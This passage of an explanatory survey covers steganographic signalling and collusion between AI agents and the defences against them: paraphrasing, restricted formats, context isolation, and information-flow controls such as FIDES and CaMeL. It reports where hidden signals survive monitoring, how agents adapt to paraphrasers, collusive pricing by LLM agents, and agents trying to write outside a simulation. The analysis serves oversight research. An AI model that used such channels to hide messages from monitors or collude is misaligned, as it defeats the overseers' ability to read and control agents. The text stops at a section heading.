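Someone who inspects the number lists sees only numbers, because the filter removed everything else. The teacher's preference for owls lies in small shifts in how often it chooses one number over another, and no single list means "owl". *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that traced most of the effect to the few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. When the researchers excluded these positions from training, the effect mostly disappeared.

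An inspector with enough lists from an unbiased teacher could in principle notice the shifts, as Cachin's warden can when the distance isn't zero. But the shifts mean "owl" only to a model whose parameters link those numbers with owls, and those parameters are the student's shared context. Cloud's team asked language models to find the trait in the data, and they failed even when given many examples. Reading the lists did not have the same effect on a model as training on them.

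A variant called phantom transfer supports this explanation. As Feng and colleagues describe it, a teacher model with a preference for something like the United Kingdom answers ordinary requests in prose. A filter then removes every answer that mentions the subject, with the help of an AI judge that knows what to look for. The remaining text can influence students with a different base model, but later work found that it still held subtle traces of the preference, which people and AI judges could often identify. This suggests that an inspector has a fair chance of reading whatever a model with a different base can learn from the data. The pattern is imperfect, since Feng and colleagues also found some weak transfer between base models.

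An inspector with access to the base model has better options. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites work that recovered a teacher's trait by searching for the instruction that best explained its data. A developer could also train a disposable copy of the student on the data and then question it, but the questions need care:

- The test should use the same standing instructions as the training. Nief and colleagues trained a student to prefer wolves under instructions that called it ChatGPT. It named the wolf 97.9% of the time under those instructions, but 0.9% of the time under instructions that called it Qwen.
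- Direct questions may miss the trait. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the right animal in everyday replies.
- The trait may change on the way. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes came to prefer something similar to the teacher's trait instead of the trait itself.

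Subliminal learning shows that related models can have a link that inspectors don't see in the text. It doesn't show that two running agents can use this link to communicate, because the student model changed through training, and agents normally aren't trained while they exchange messages.

### Conventions that grow out of contact

Agents that interact repeatedly can build a code as they go. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) uses a game to study this. In each round, two agents choose a letter from a list, and each gains 100 points if they match and loses 50 if they don't. With ten letters, an agent that chose at random would lose 35 points a round on average. Once two agents happen to match, each has a reason to repeat its letter and to expect the other to do the same.

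In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) looked for codes in messages that contained only numbers. Pairs of GPT-4o agents played four standard games about cooperation. The researchers told them to communicate in each round by writing ten numbers, but didn't tell them what the numbers should mean. For comparison, other pairs wrote ten numbers without being told to communicate.

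The agents' numbers were nearly random when they had no purpose, and much more predictable when the agents were meant to communicate with them. In a game called Harmony, where cooperating is always best, fives made up 65% of the numbers in one-round games and 83% in ten-round games. Repetition had a similar effect in one other game, Snowdrift, where the most common number's share rose from 25% to 45%. It made little difference in Stag Hunt, and slightly reduced the most common number's share in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

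The agents probably took these numbers from the payoff table. In all four one-round games, the most common number was an amount that the table gave both players when they made the same choice, as we would expect if the agents were using a focal point. A monitor with the same table could have guessed that number.

A predictable message may also carry very little information. An agent that always writes five, for example, tells its partner nothing. To establish that the numbers were a working code, the researchers would have had to show that the numbers varied with what the sender meant to do and that the receiver acted on them. The effects on cooperation were small and inconsistent, so this experiment is better evidence of shared habits than of a code.

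An experiment by the company Emergence AI followed eight small populations of agents in simulated worlds for days or weeks. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, reports that the agents developed their own expressions, although nobody had asked them to or rewarded them for it. Agents in one world called independent reviewers "cold hands", and agents in another used "the ledger remembers" to warn that someone's conduct could be held against them later. Agents soon used these phrases without explaining them.

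*En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* (Fernández de Lis, 2026), which seems to cover the same experiment, reports that up to half the messages in some worlds were indecipherable. According to its headline, the agents did this to shut humans out. The slang is weak evidence of that motive, since engineers and doctors also develop shorthand that outsiders can't follow. In *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*, Downes (2026) reports that the agents used less slang when different models took part, so common training may help new expressions spread.

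In a much larger study, *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*, Baronchelli (2026) followed new names through 2.6 million messages from simulated towns, grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names in every setting, but few caught on, and those that did spread mainly among agents that had been exposed to them. Most of the names that spread across a town within hours referred to tools and proposals. Agents in one town also coined a burst of new names when they tried to write outside their simulation. One case can't establish that such bursts are a warning sign, but a monitor could count new names without understanding them.

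Separate populations in that study settled on different names, much as the colonists could have reversed their lantern code. A glossary from one group of agents may therefore be useless for another. But a monitor that keeps one group's whole record has an advantage over one that judges each message alone, because it can often see an expression being introduced and explained before it becomes shorthand. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that some pairs of models with a shared history conveyed a private fact through messages that a monitor without that history approved.

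### When does coordination become collusion?

Agents that share slang or make the same choices aren't necessarily doing anything wrong. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of agents, defines collusion as some of the agents coordinating to pursue a goal other than the group's stated goal. The audit sets tasks with a measurable joint score, so it can express any harm as regret, the gap between the best possible score and the group's actual score.

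Suppose the best possible schedule for a team of agents is worth 100 points, but two agents reserve the best slots for each other and the team gets only 88. The 12-point shortfall is called regret. If the same agents average 95 when none of them has a second goal, ordinary incompetence explains about 5 points of the regret and leaves about 7 unexplained.

*Colosseum* examines messages and actions together because agents can discuss a plan without carrying it out, or act on one they never discussed. A content monitor would flag the first case and miss the second. Measuring regret, the gap between the agents' result and the best possible one, avoids this problem. However, the auditor must know the best possible result, which can be done in a designed task but rarely in a real business.

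Pricing is the clearest case of coordination without discussion. Two sellers who both keep their prices high might share a profit of 100 each month. If one of them undercuts the other, it takes nearly all 100 once, but a price war then leaves both with nothing. When a seller values next month's profit at δ times this month's, keeping the price high is worth

50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50/(1 − δ)

This is at least 100 if δ is 1/2 or more. Neither seller has to send a message, as long as each expects undercutting the other to start a price war.

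Computer programs can learn to behave this way. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs could learn to set high prices and punish a rival that cut its price, but only after very long training in a simulated market. Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms and told them to maximise long-run profit. The agents could see past prices but couldn't write to each other. They soon settled on prices above the competitive level, and their written plans suggested that they did so partly to avoid a price war.

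Small changes in the instructions affected how much the agents charged. Agents told that pricing below a competitor usually sells more charged less than agents warned only against undermining profit, but both charged more than the competitive price. Ryan Lin and colleagues later reported that agents in markets with several products tended to divide the products between them without being told to collude, much as some bidders did in the spectrum auctions.

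These were simulated markets with few sellers, and the main experiments by Fish and colleagues used the same model on both sides. Real markets have changing costs, new competitors and firms that use different software. The results show that high prices can arise this way, but not how often they do.

*Colosseum* wouldn't define the pricing agents' behavior as collusion, because each agent pursued the goal its owner had set. The customers lost out, but their interests weren't part of that goal. Competition law in the United States and Europe generally requires an agreement or contact between firms, and a firm that merely expects its rivals to keep prices high has made neither. A content monitor would also have nothing to flag, since the only signals are the public prices. A regulator would have to compare those prices with what competition should have produced.

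### Able, instructed or unprompted

How worrying a test result is depends heavily on what the researchers told the agents. There is strong evidence that agents can make matching choices without an agreement, which Sinishaw and colleagues tested in about 53,000 runs. The evidence is much weaker for arbitrary codes between models that have never interacted, as the game with the cat and the dog shows.

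Tests that instruct agents to coordinate show that the agents can follow the instruction. These tests are useful for building detectors, because the tester knows which conversations contain coordination. But an operator can't use them to estimate how often agents will coordinate on their own. For example, the number messages became predictable only when the researchers told the agents to communicate.

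"Unprompted" can mean only that nobody told the agents to coordinate, or also that nobody gave them a reason to. The pricing agents had a reason, because high prices served their goal. The evidence for this kind of coordination is fairly strong in simulations but limited outside them. There is good evidence that the Emergence agents invented slang without being rewarded for it, but slang becomes collusion only if agents use it against someone. The agents that found a shared message board during OpenAI's evaluations in 2026 came closer to collusion, because they developed rules there to coordinate their work, as Baronchelli describes.

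Evidence of unprompted collusion would be stronger if agents worked against their assigned goal without any reward for it and chose their words to avoid detection by a monitor. An auditor could test for this by running the same task with an instruction to collude, with only a reward for colluding, and with neither. If the harm appears only with the instruction, the operator can mostly prevent it by controlling who writes the instructions. If the reward alone causes it, the operator has to change what the agents gain from the outcome, because they can collude even when their instructions never mention it.

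## What do rewriting and restricted formats remove?

A monitor that can't detect whether a message carries a signal can still reword the message before delivering it, or pass on only the parts that the task needs. How much of the signal either method removes depends on which part of the message carries it.

### Five places for a signal

Suppose an office's AI agent writes to a furniture supplier's agent, "We'd like the blue chairs, delivered on Tuesday. The old ones give people sore backs." A paraphraser is a model that rewords a message before delivery. It might turn this into "Please send the chairs in blue on Tuesday. People get backache from their current ones." A restricted format is an interface that passes on only the fields the task needs, in one standard form. It would deliver just "item: chair; colour: blue; day: Tuesday".

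| Where the signal sits | In the example | After a faithful paraphrase | After the restricted format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | "We'd like" instead of "We want" | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Order of sentences | The request comes before the complaint | Gone only if the paraphraser reorders them | Gone |
| Which facts the message mentions | The sore backs | Still there | Gone |
| Which option the sender chose | Blue, Tuesday | Still there | Still there |
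| Whether the sender wrote at all | An order arrived today | Still there | Still there |

The censor who changed "dead" to "deceased" could remove only a signal in the first row.

A paraphrase is faithful if the receiver can do its job equally well with it. The supplier has to send blue chairs on Tuesday whichever version it reads. If the two agents have agreed that blue means "yes", the supplier also gets the "yes". More generally, write *c*(*m*) for the content that the receiver needs from a message *m*, and *m*′ for the rewritten message. Faithfulness means that *c*(*m*′) = *c*(*m*). If the signal is some function *g* of that content, then

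*g*(*c*(*m*′)) = *g*(*c*(*m*))

and the signal survives any faithful rewrite, however skilful. How much a sender can convey in this way depends on how much freedom the task leaves it. An agent that may pick any of four equally suitable colours can send two bits. Pandey and colleagues cite a more general result by Sumeet Motwani and colleagues, which limits what can get past an ideal paraphraser to the entropy of the message's meaning.

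### What paraphrasers removed in tests

Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed paraphrasing as a defence in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (October 2023). They tested it on a model that had learned to hide information in its choice of words, and paraphrasing removed most of the hidden information. Later researchers have tried placing signals elsewhere in the text.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026), Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues trained models to hide one bit in summaries of loan applications. The bit settled whether the receiver should accept or reject the application. The applicant's finances alone pointed to the right decision only about 70% of the time. The researchers hid the bit in six ways, two for each of three levels, and then had a model rewrite 1,000 summaries of each kind under two instructions.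 The mild instruction was to reword the summary while keeping every detail. The aggressive one was to disrupt every possible hidden signal while keeping the meaning. The table gives the share of decisions the receiver got right.

| Where the signal sat | Original text | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, first method | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting, second method | 100% | 96% | 74% |
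| Wording, first method | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Wording, second method | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Meaning, first method | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Meaning, second method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphraser removed only one of the six signals. The aggressive one was much better at removing signals in formatting and wording but hardly affected those in the meaning. The 38% is also less reassuring than it looks, because it is below the 50% expected from guessing. The rewriting had partly reversed the signal, and a receiver that realised this could reverse its reading.

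Aggressive rewriting also damaged the summaries. An AI judge found that the relevant facts survived in 97% of the mild rewrites it checked but in only 84% of the aggressive ones. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount. Anwar and colleagues then rewrote 2,000 summaries with no hidden signal and gave them to a model that had none of the codes. Its overall accuracy fell from 69% to 66%, but the share of applications it correctly rejected, out of those it should have rejected, fell from 67% to 59%. The rewrites had blurred or dropped the exact figures that justified rejection. An operator who adds a paraphraser could therefore unknowingly bias the decisions of a system that uses no hidden signals.

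The researchers planted these signals by training on clear examples. Signals that a model develops by itself may be less regular, and so easier to destroy.

Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, studied signals in the higher-level patterns of a model's written reasoning, which a paraphraser tends to keep because they are part of the argument. They tested four open models on maths and science questions and compared these signals with ones that depended on particular phrases. Each piece of reasoning carried about four to six hidden bits. After an ordinary paraphrase, the receiver recovered the whole hidden message this often:

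| | Signal in higher-level patterns | Signal in phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Maths questions | 30% to 86% | 12% to 78% |
| Science questions | 89% to 99% | 76% to 90% |

The patterns survived better than the phrases for every model on both sets of questions. But the phrases also survived surprisingly well, given that a paraphraser is supposed to replace them. When Zhou and May used a different model as the paraphraser, recovery on the maths questions fell by 38 points in one case and rose by 29 in another. An operator therefore can't assume that a paraphraser that worked in someone else's test will work on its own agents.

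Zhou and May then told the paraphraser which pattern to look for and asked it to flatten that pattern while keeping the rest of the meaning. They tried this with three models on the science questions.

| Model | Whole message recovered, ordinary paraphrase | Whole message recovered, informed paraphrase | Bits wrong, ordinary paraphrase | Bits wrong, informed paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 41% | 0.2% | 27% |
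| Qwen3.5-122B | 92% | 20% | 1.9% | 35% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 89% | 20% | 2.4% | 37% |

That is a large improvement, but random guessing would get all four or five bits right only 3% to 6% of the time, so part of the signal still got through. If the errors are random, a bit that arrives wrong 37% of the time still conveys about 0.05 bits of information, which can add up over many messages. The result also covers only one pattern, and the paraphraser knew what it was, while a monitor usually doesn't know the pattern of a prearranged signal.

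Agents can also adapt to a paraphraser. Dineen and colleagues found that rewriting cut recovery over an established channel from 98.8% to 45%. But pairs of agents that had a paraphraser between them from the start reached 75% to 87.5% recovery by round 60.

### Making hidden content readable

Anwar and colleagues also trained a paraphraser to reveal hidden content instead of scrambling it. They started with a model that had learned to track a series of coin flips, using codewords for heads and tails in its written reasoning. The model was both sender and receiver, since it used this reasoning to work out its final answer. The researchers also gave the reasoning to a reference reader, a trusted model that was about as able as the receiver but didn't know the codewords. The reasoning improved the reference reader's accuracy by only about 8% as much as it improved the receiver's. Anwar and colleagues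 call the difference between the two improvements the steganographic gap.

A paraphraser can narrow this gap by helping the reference reader or by confusing the receiver. Ordinary scrambling confuses the receiver, which stops the signal without helping the monitor understand it. The researchers therefore rewarded their paraphraser for a small gap and penalised it whenever its rewriting changed the receiver's answer, so it had to make the notes clearer to the reference reader to score well. After training, it had almost eliminated the gap, and the receiver did as well as before. A second paraphraser, trained the same way but without the reward for a small gap, made little difference to what the reference reader could understand.

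The sentry in Boston harbour could have worked out the lantern code by watching many signals and seeing what Conant did after each one. The paraphraser got this kind of evidence in training, because the reward depended on how the receiver used the notes. A readable version is also more useful to a monitor than a scrambled one, since it shows what the agents were telling each other.

The test was easy, though, because the code had only a few words, every question had a known answer, and the researchers could run the receiver as often as they liked. The paraphraser would learn nothing from a receiver that pretended not to understand the notes, or from a signal that the agents used only once.

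### Using rewriting to test for hidden signals

Rewriting can also serve as a test, even if nobody delivers the rewritten text. If a model's reasoning contains hidden content that helps it, removing that content should make the reasoning less useful. Anthropic has used this idea to check whether its models learn to encode their reasoning during reinforcement learning. Fabien Roger described the method in 2025, and the company applied it to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026:

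1. Collect reasoning that led the model to correct answers.
2. Have another model paraphrase it.
3. Take two copies of the base model, from before the reinforcement learning, and train one on the original reasoning and the other on the paraphrased version.
4. Compare the two copies on new problems.

If a copy of the model that learned from the original text does better than one that learned from the paraphrase, the paraphrase may have removed something hidden. If the two do equally well, the model apparently didn't need any hidden content.

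Anwar and colleagues object that both results are ambiguous. The copies could come out equal because there was no hidden content, because the paraphrase preserved it and both copies learned from it, or because neither copy learned to use it from a limited number of examples. They could differ because of hidden content, or because the paraphraser dropped legitimate steps or produced text that is harder to learn from. Roger had already pointed out most of these problems. The loan summaries show that they are real. The mild paraphraser, whose instruction Anwar and colleagues adapted from Roger's, missed five of the six signals, and the aggressive one damaged up to 24% of the summaries.

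These objections are valid for any single result, but the comparison still has some value. Anwar and colleagues tested only the paraphrasing step, and on loan summaries, whereas Roger had written his instruction for mathematical reasoning. A tester can also measure what the paraphraser misses by planting known signals in the reasoning and seeing which ones survive. To measure the damage it does, the tester can paraphrase reasoning that the model wrote before reinforcement learning, when it presumably had no code, and see how much less useful the text becomes. If a paraphraser reliably removes planted wording signals and the two copies still do equally well, the model probably wasn't relying on a wording signal that the copies could learn. The tester would still learn nothing about signals in the meaning.

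Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used rewording together with an outside reader to look for a private convention between two models that had trained together. In a natural language autoencoder, one model (the writer) describes another model's internal activity in English, and a second (the reader) reconstructs the activity from the description. Developers usually judge the pair by how accurate the reconstruction is. But a pair that swapped the meanings of its words would do equally well, as the colonists would have with their lantern code reversed. Write *W* for the writer, *R* for the reader, and σ for any one-to-one exchange of texts. If the writer applies σ and the reader undoes it, then

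(*R* ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ *W*) = *R* ∘ *W*

The reconstruction is exactly the same, so its accuracy can't reveal the exchange, even though the description would mislead a person who took it at face value.

In Denamganaï's test, a reader saw the writer's description of a conversation and had to rank a true account of that conversation above up to eight false ones, which differed from the true one in one or two claims. If a writer and reader share a private convention, that reader should do better than an outsider, so Denamganaï compared each writer's own reader with one that had never trained with that writer. A second round used a reworded true account to check that the readers weren't just matching phrases. The scores below are scaled so that 0% is the reader's score with an unrelated description and 100% is a perfect score.

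| Qwen pair | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| The pair's own reader | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Outside reader | 18.1% | 7.3% |

The pair's own reader had no advantage over the other reader, so there was no sign of a private convention. After rewording, the scores were too low to distinguish from zero, which suggests that both readers had relied on the accounts' wording rather than their claims.

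A second pair was built on Google's Gemma model. Its own reader scored 12.2 points higher than the outsider on the original wording, which would fit a private convention. After rewording, however, the same reader scored 18 points lower than the outsider, and Denamganaï has no explanation for the reversal. The test included only 93 conversations, so the evidence for a convention is weak.

### Passing on only the answer

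Pandey and colleagues tried a restricted format on their incident-routing task, in which one agent tells another which of 16 routes to take. A simple program between the two agents looks for the route in the first agent's message and passes on one fixed text for that route, or "reject" if it finds no valid one. It discards everything else, including the one-sentence summary. The second agent's decisions don't change, because it would have extracted the same route from the full message. The researchers confirmed this in 57,344 comparisons. A receiver that had previously recovered the private bit every time now got it right 49.95% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

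This result concerns one way of leaking the bit, but Pandey and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every sender. There is a short way to see why it holds. Take one route, and a private bit *B* that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Let *a* be the chance that the program's output *C* is wrong when the bit is 0, and *b* the chance that it is wrong when the bit is 1. The overall error rate is then ε = (*a* + *b*)/2. Suppose that *b* is at least as large as *a*. Whatever the bit is, the correct route comes out with probability at least 1 − *b*, so we can treat the output as coming from one of two cases, with chance picking the case without regard to the bit:

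- With probability 1 − *b*, the output is the correct route. It is the same for both values of the bit, so it reveals nothing about it.
- With probability *b*, the output may depend on the bit in any way. It can reveal at most one bit, because there is only one to reveal.

Even someone who knew which case applied would learn at most *b* bits on average. Therefore

I(*B*;*C*) ≤ (1 − *b*) × 0 + *b* × 1 = *b* ≤ *a* + *b* = 2ε

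Each route has its own error rate, and averaging over the routes gives the same limit in terms of the overall rate.

In the experiment, the output was wrong for 115 of 8,192 incidents, or 1.40%. Each message therefore leaked at most 0.028 bits of information about the private bit, and no receiver could have guessed the bit correctly more than 51.4% of the time. With this format, a sender can leak more only by making more errors, which the operator can count once it learns the true routes.

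A shared key can defeat even an auditor with every message and every private record, but it doesn't help the sender leak more through the restricted format. The format doesn't deliver the text that the receiver would need the key to read, and the proof still works. For any particular key, the sender has some error rate and leaks at most twice that rate. The key is independent of the private record, so the receiver learns nothing about the bit from the key alone, and averaging over all possible keys gives 2ε again. The agents could use a key to disguise deliberate mistakes as accidental ones, but they couldn't leak more with each mistake.

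The guarantee assumes that the private fact is as likely to be true as false. A limit of 0.028 bits wouldn't protect a rare diagnosis, whose entropy can be lower than that. Pandey and colleagues' more general limit covers such facts but is even looser, at 0.163 bits. The guarantee also applies to only one message at a time. If an agent holds the same private fact throughout, the limits for 36 messages at this error rate add up to more than one bit and guarantee nothing.

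The routing task also has only one right answer for each incident. Where several answers are acceptable, the sender can signal through its choice without making any mistakes, as bidders in the spectrum auctions still could after the FCC limited them to nine bid amounts. The format also doesn't control when the agent sends a message. An operator could control timing separately by having the program send something at fixed times, whether or not the agent has anything to report.

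### The cost of a fixed form

A restricted format suits incident routing because the designers could list every useful answer in advance. They can't do that for an agent that reports research findings, explains a fault in a program or negotiates a contract. Even in the routing task, the program threw away a summary that a human engineer might have wanted to read. Pandey and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't cover receivers that need free text.

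Each field that designers add gives the sender more room to hide a signal, unless the task fully determines its value. Five fields with eight options each can hold 15 bits, still far less than the 312 bits that a 20-word sentence from a vocabulary of 50,000 words could in theory hold.

Zhou and May tested an extreme restriction, in which a model may write only its final answer, not its reasoning. Accuracy fell by 20 to 33 percentage points on the science questions and 28 to 43 on the maths questions. Restricting the messages between two agents needn't reduce accuracy that much, because the first agent can reason at length in private and send only its conclusion. But the second agent then can't check the reasoning, and that check may be the main purpose of having two agents.

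A designer can send routine decisions through fixed fields and run a paraphraser on any text that must remain free-form. Even after paraphrasing, that text can still carry a signal in its content, so the safest design lets an agent write free text only if the agent can't access private records that the task doesn't require.

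## Does keeping agents' contexts apart help?

Unlike rewriting and restricted formats, which change the message, context isolation limits what the agents have in common by keeping them from sharing memory, history or side channels. If Revere and Conant had never been in touch before that Tuesday, Conant would have understood the lanterns no better than the sentry did.

An operator can separate AI agents more thoroughly than a warden can separate prisoners, because software can start each agent with an empty memory. But isolation can't remove every source of shared context:

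| Source of shared context | What an operator can cut | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | The channels through which agents could agree, and their notes of past agreements | An agreement that someone wrote into both agents' instructions |
| History of interaction | Shared memory stores, and each agent's record of earlier tasks | Whatever the agents exchange during the current task |
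| Common knowledge | Facts about the current task or partner that an agent doesn't need | General knowledge, which is in the model's parameters |
| Common training | Nothing, unless the operator uses different models | Shared habits and any planted backdoors |

Clearing memory should work well against conventions that agents build up through contact. In the letter-matching game with ten letters, two agents that have settled on a letter match every time, while two that remember nothing and choose at random match one time in ten. But real models don't choose at random, so they would match more often.

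Operators can also avoid telling an agent who its partner is. In the game with the cat and the dog, GPT-5.2 relied on the light far more often when it knew its partner was an identical copy of itself. An agent might still guess its partner's identity from how the partner writes.

### Do models from different makers share less?

Using models from different families may weaken the link that shared training creates between agents. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 interpreted a lit bulb in opposite ways. Models from different families made matching choices less often than models from the same family, and agents in mixed groups used less slang. In subliminal learning, the teacher's trait mostly did not transfer to students built on a different base model.

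None of these tests measured how much secret information two isolated agents could pass, so they support mixing models only indirectly. They also suggest that mixing works better against arbitrary codes than against focal points. Mixing doesn't help when two models default to the same choice, and models from different companies may do so because they are trained on much of the same public text. The Llama and Qwen models that Aharon's team tested, for example, both tended to pick the first option on a list.

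Models that read a signal differently can also come to agree through repeated contact. Gemini consistently took a lit bulb to mean a cat, so a partner from another maker could learn that reading after a few rounds in which both saw the result. An operator who mixes models therefore still needs to keep their histories separate.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists have been trying to isolate untrusted programs since the 1970s. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) lists several ways a program could leak a customer's confidential data to the program's owner. The program could remember the data until its owner next used it, save the data in a file, hide the data in the customer's bill, or slow the computer down in a pattern that another program could detect.

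Lampson's first rule was that a confined program must be memoryless, keeping nothing from one use to the next. He then considered total isolation, in which the program may not call any other program. That would be enough, but he dismissed it as "quite impractical" because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He replaced it with a rule he called transitivity, which lets a confined program call another program only if the customer trusts that program or it is also confined.

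Some channels, such as the bill, have to stay open. For these, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything the program puts into the channel. The customer works out the bill from published prices, and the program's owner can only accept or refuse the job. To mask a signal in the computer's speed, the operating system would have to slow the program down or create pointless activity, which Lampson warned could be inefficient. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing such channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably.

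Lampson's rules still apply to AI agents, but his memoryless rule achieves less. Clearing an agent's memory removes what it learned on earlier tasks but not the parameters it shares with every other copy of the model, so two copies can start every task with the same expectations. Schroeder de Witt argues that they can use even a tiny leftover channel to send the most damaging fact.

### Making the output independent of the secret

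Confinement can also work on the secret itself. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced a condition called noninterference. In SRI's summary, one part of a system doesn't interfere with another if nothing it does can influence what the other part later sees. For a program that handles secrets, this means that changing the secret must not change the public output. If the program makes random choices, the probabilities must stay the same. For every public input *x*, every output *o* and every pair of secrets *s* and *s*′,

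P(*o* | *x*, *s*) = P(*o* | *x*, *s*′)

In the incident-routing example, *x* is the correct route and *s* is the private yes-or-no fact. The coin-tossing sender meets the condition, and the copying sender fails it.

Noninterference is a condition on two runs of the same program with different secrets, but a monitor of live traffic sees each incident only once, with one set of private facts. This is why the monitor couldn't tell the two senders apart. A designer who controls the program can prove that the condition holds before anyone uses the program, or test it by running the same incident twice and reversing the private fact the second time.

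The condition has to cover everything the receiver can see, including any secret key it shares with the sender. When it holds for all of that, shared training no longer matters, because a model can't signal a fact even to an identical copy of itself if the fact has no effect on anything it sends.

### Labels that follow the data

It is hard to show that a language model has ignored something it has read, so current designs usually assume that everything it writes may depend on everything it has read. These designs label data and use ordinary software to block forbidden flows. They are mainly meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads, but the labels can also limit leaks.

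One such design is FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Each piece of data has one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. Anything derived from two pieces of data is trusted only if both are, and only people who may read both may read the result. Before the agent uses a tool to send information, FIDES can check two rules:

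- The decision to use the tool must not depend on untrusted data.
- Everyone who will receive the information must be allowed to read it.

Suppose Bob asks his assistant to summarise two emails and send the summary to Carol. Ann, Bob and Carol may read the first email, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read the second. The assistant handles the request in four steps:

1. The planner, which is the model that chooses the actions, asks for the emails. FIDES stores them and gives the planner only their names, so their text can't influence its plan.
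2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary.
3. FIDES labels the summary as untrusted and readable only by Bob and Carol, the two people who may read both emails.
4. The planner asks to send the stored summary to Carol. FIDES allows this, because the choice of action and recipient came from Bob's request and Carol may read the summary.

If one of the emails contained an instruction to send everything to a stranger, the second model might write a bad summary, but it couldn't send anything. If Bob had asked the assistant to send the summary to Dan, FIDES would have blocked it.

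FIDES can apply these rules without interpreting the summary. Under the second rule, Harrison's telegram about the patient would have been as secret as the bomb test, because he wrote it knowing the result. However innocent the telegram looked, the rule would have kept it off any line that an uncleared telegraph clerk could read.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks and prompt-injection attacks. The table shows the number of successful attacks and the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack. The attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly or that the researchers' policies allowed.

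| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, rules enforced | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The rules stopped the attacks in both agents. FIDES hid untrusted text from the planner, which let the agent complete more tasks than it did with the rules alone, but average completion across the four settings still fell from 84% to 50%. Some of this loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. The rules made other failures unavoidable because many banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file the rules treated as untrusted.

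FIDES is weaker against a sender that wants to leak. It tracks the data that an agent passes on, but an observer may also learn something from which tools the agent uses, or in what order. NorthCoast's bid on Harrisburg was a signal of this kind. Costa and colleagues deliberately don't block these signals, because full noninterference would stop an agent from doing almost anything publicly visible once it had read a secret. Their model also excludes signals sent through timing. FIDES can also make exceptions for yes-or-no answers, because a single bit is too small to hold an attacker's instructions. That is reasonable protection against prompt injection, but a yes-or-no answer can still reveal a secret such as a diagnosis.

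CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a similar separation. Its planner writes a complete program from the user's request before seeing any untrusted data. A special interpreter then runs the program and, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, records where each value came from and who may read it. Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of other agents, but Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on its policy checks halved its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

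Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking, including cases where a value reveals a secret because the program skipped a step. They built a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that every program written in it satisfies a form of noninterference. Their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks, and it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with its policy checks turned off. The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes, which can reveal one bit per run. It also depends on the exceptions that programmers write into the code, though an auditor can at least see these.

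### Keeping the labels between agents

Labels protect a group of agents only if they stay attached to text as it passes from one agent to the next. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested groups in which every agent ran CaMeL in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. When one agent included untrusted text in its request to another, the second agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. The researchers prove that this can happen in any such group with at least two agents and one untrusted source, if the agents can freely build requests from what their tools return.

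Their solution splits each request into two parts. The first is an instruction, which must not depend on anything a tool returned. The second holds the data and its labels, which the receiving agent's planner can't see. In tests on five models, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% with no protection to 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and to 0.0% with the two-part requests.

CaMeL itself caused most of the drop in task completion. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the two-part requests lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. If this trend continues, this kind of isolation will reduce task completion less as models improve.

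Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without any rules about who may read what, so the 0.0% shows protection against hijacking, not against leaks. Even with two-part requests, untrusted data can determine which branch of a plan an agent follows. A cooperating sender and receiver could use that choice as a signal.

### When isolation failed at OpenAI

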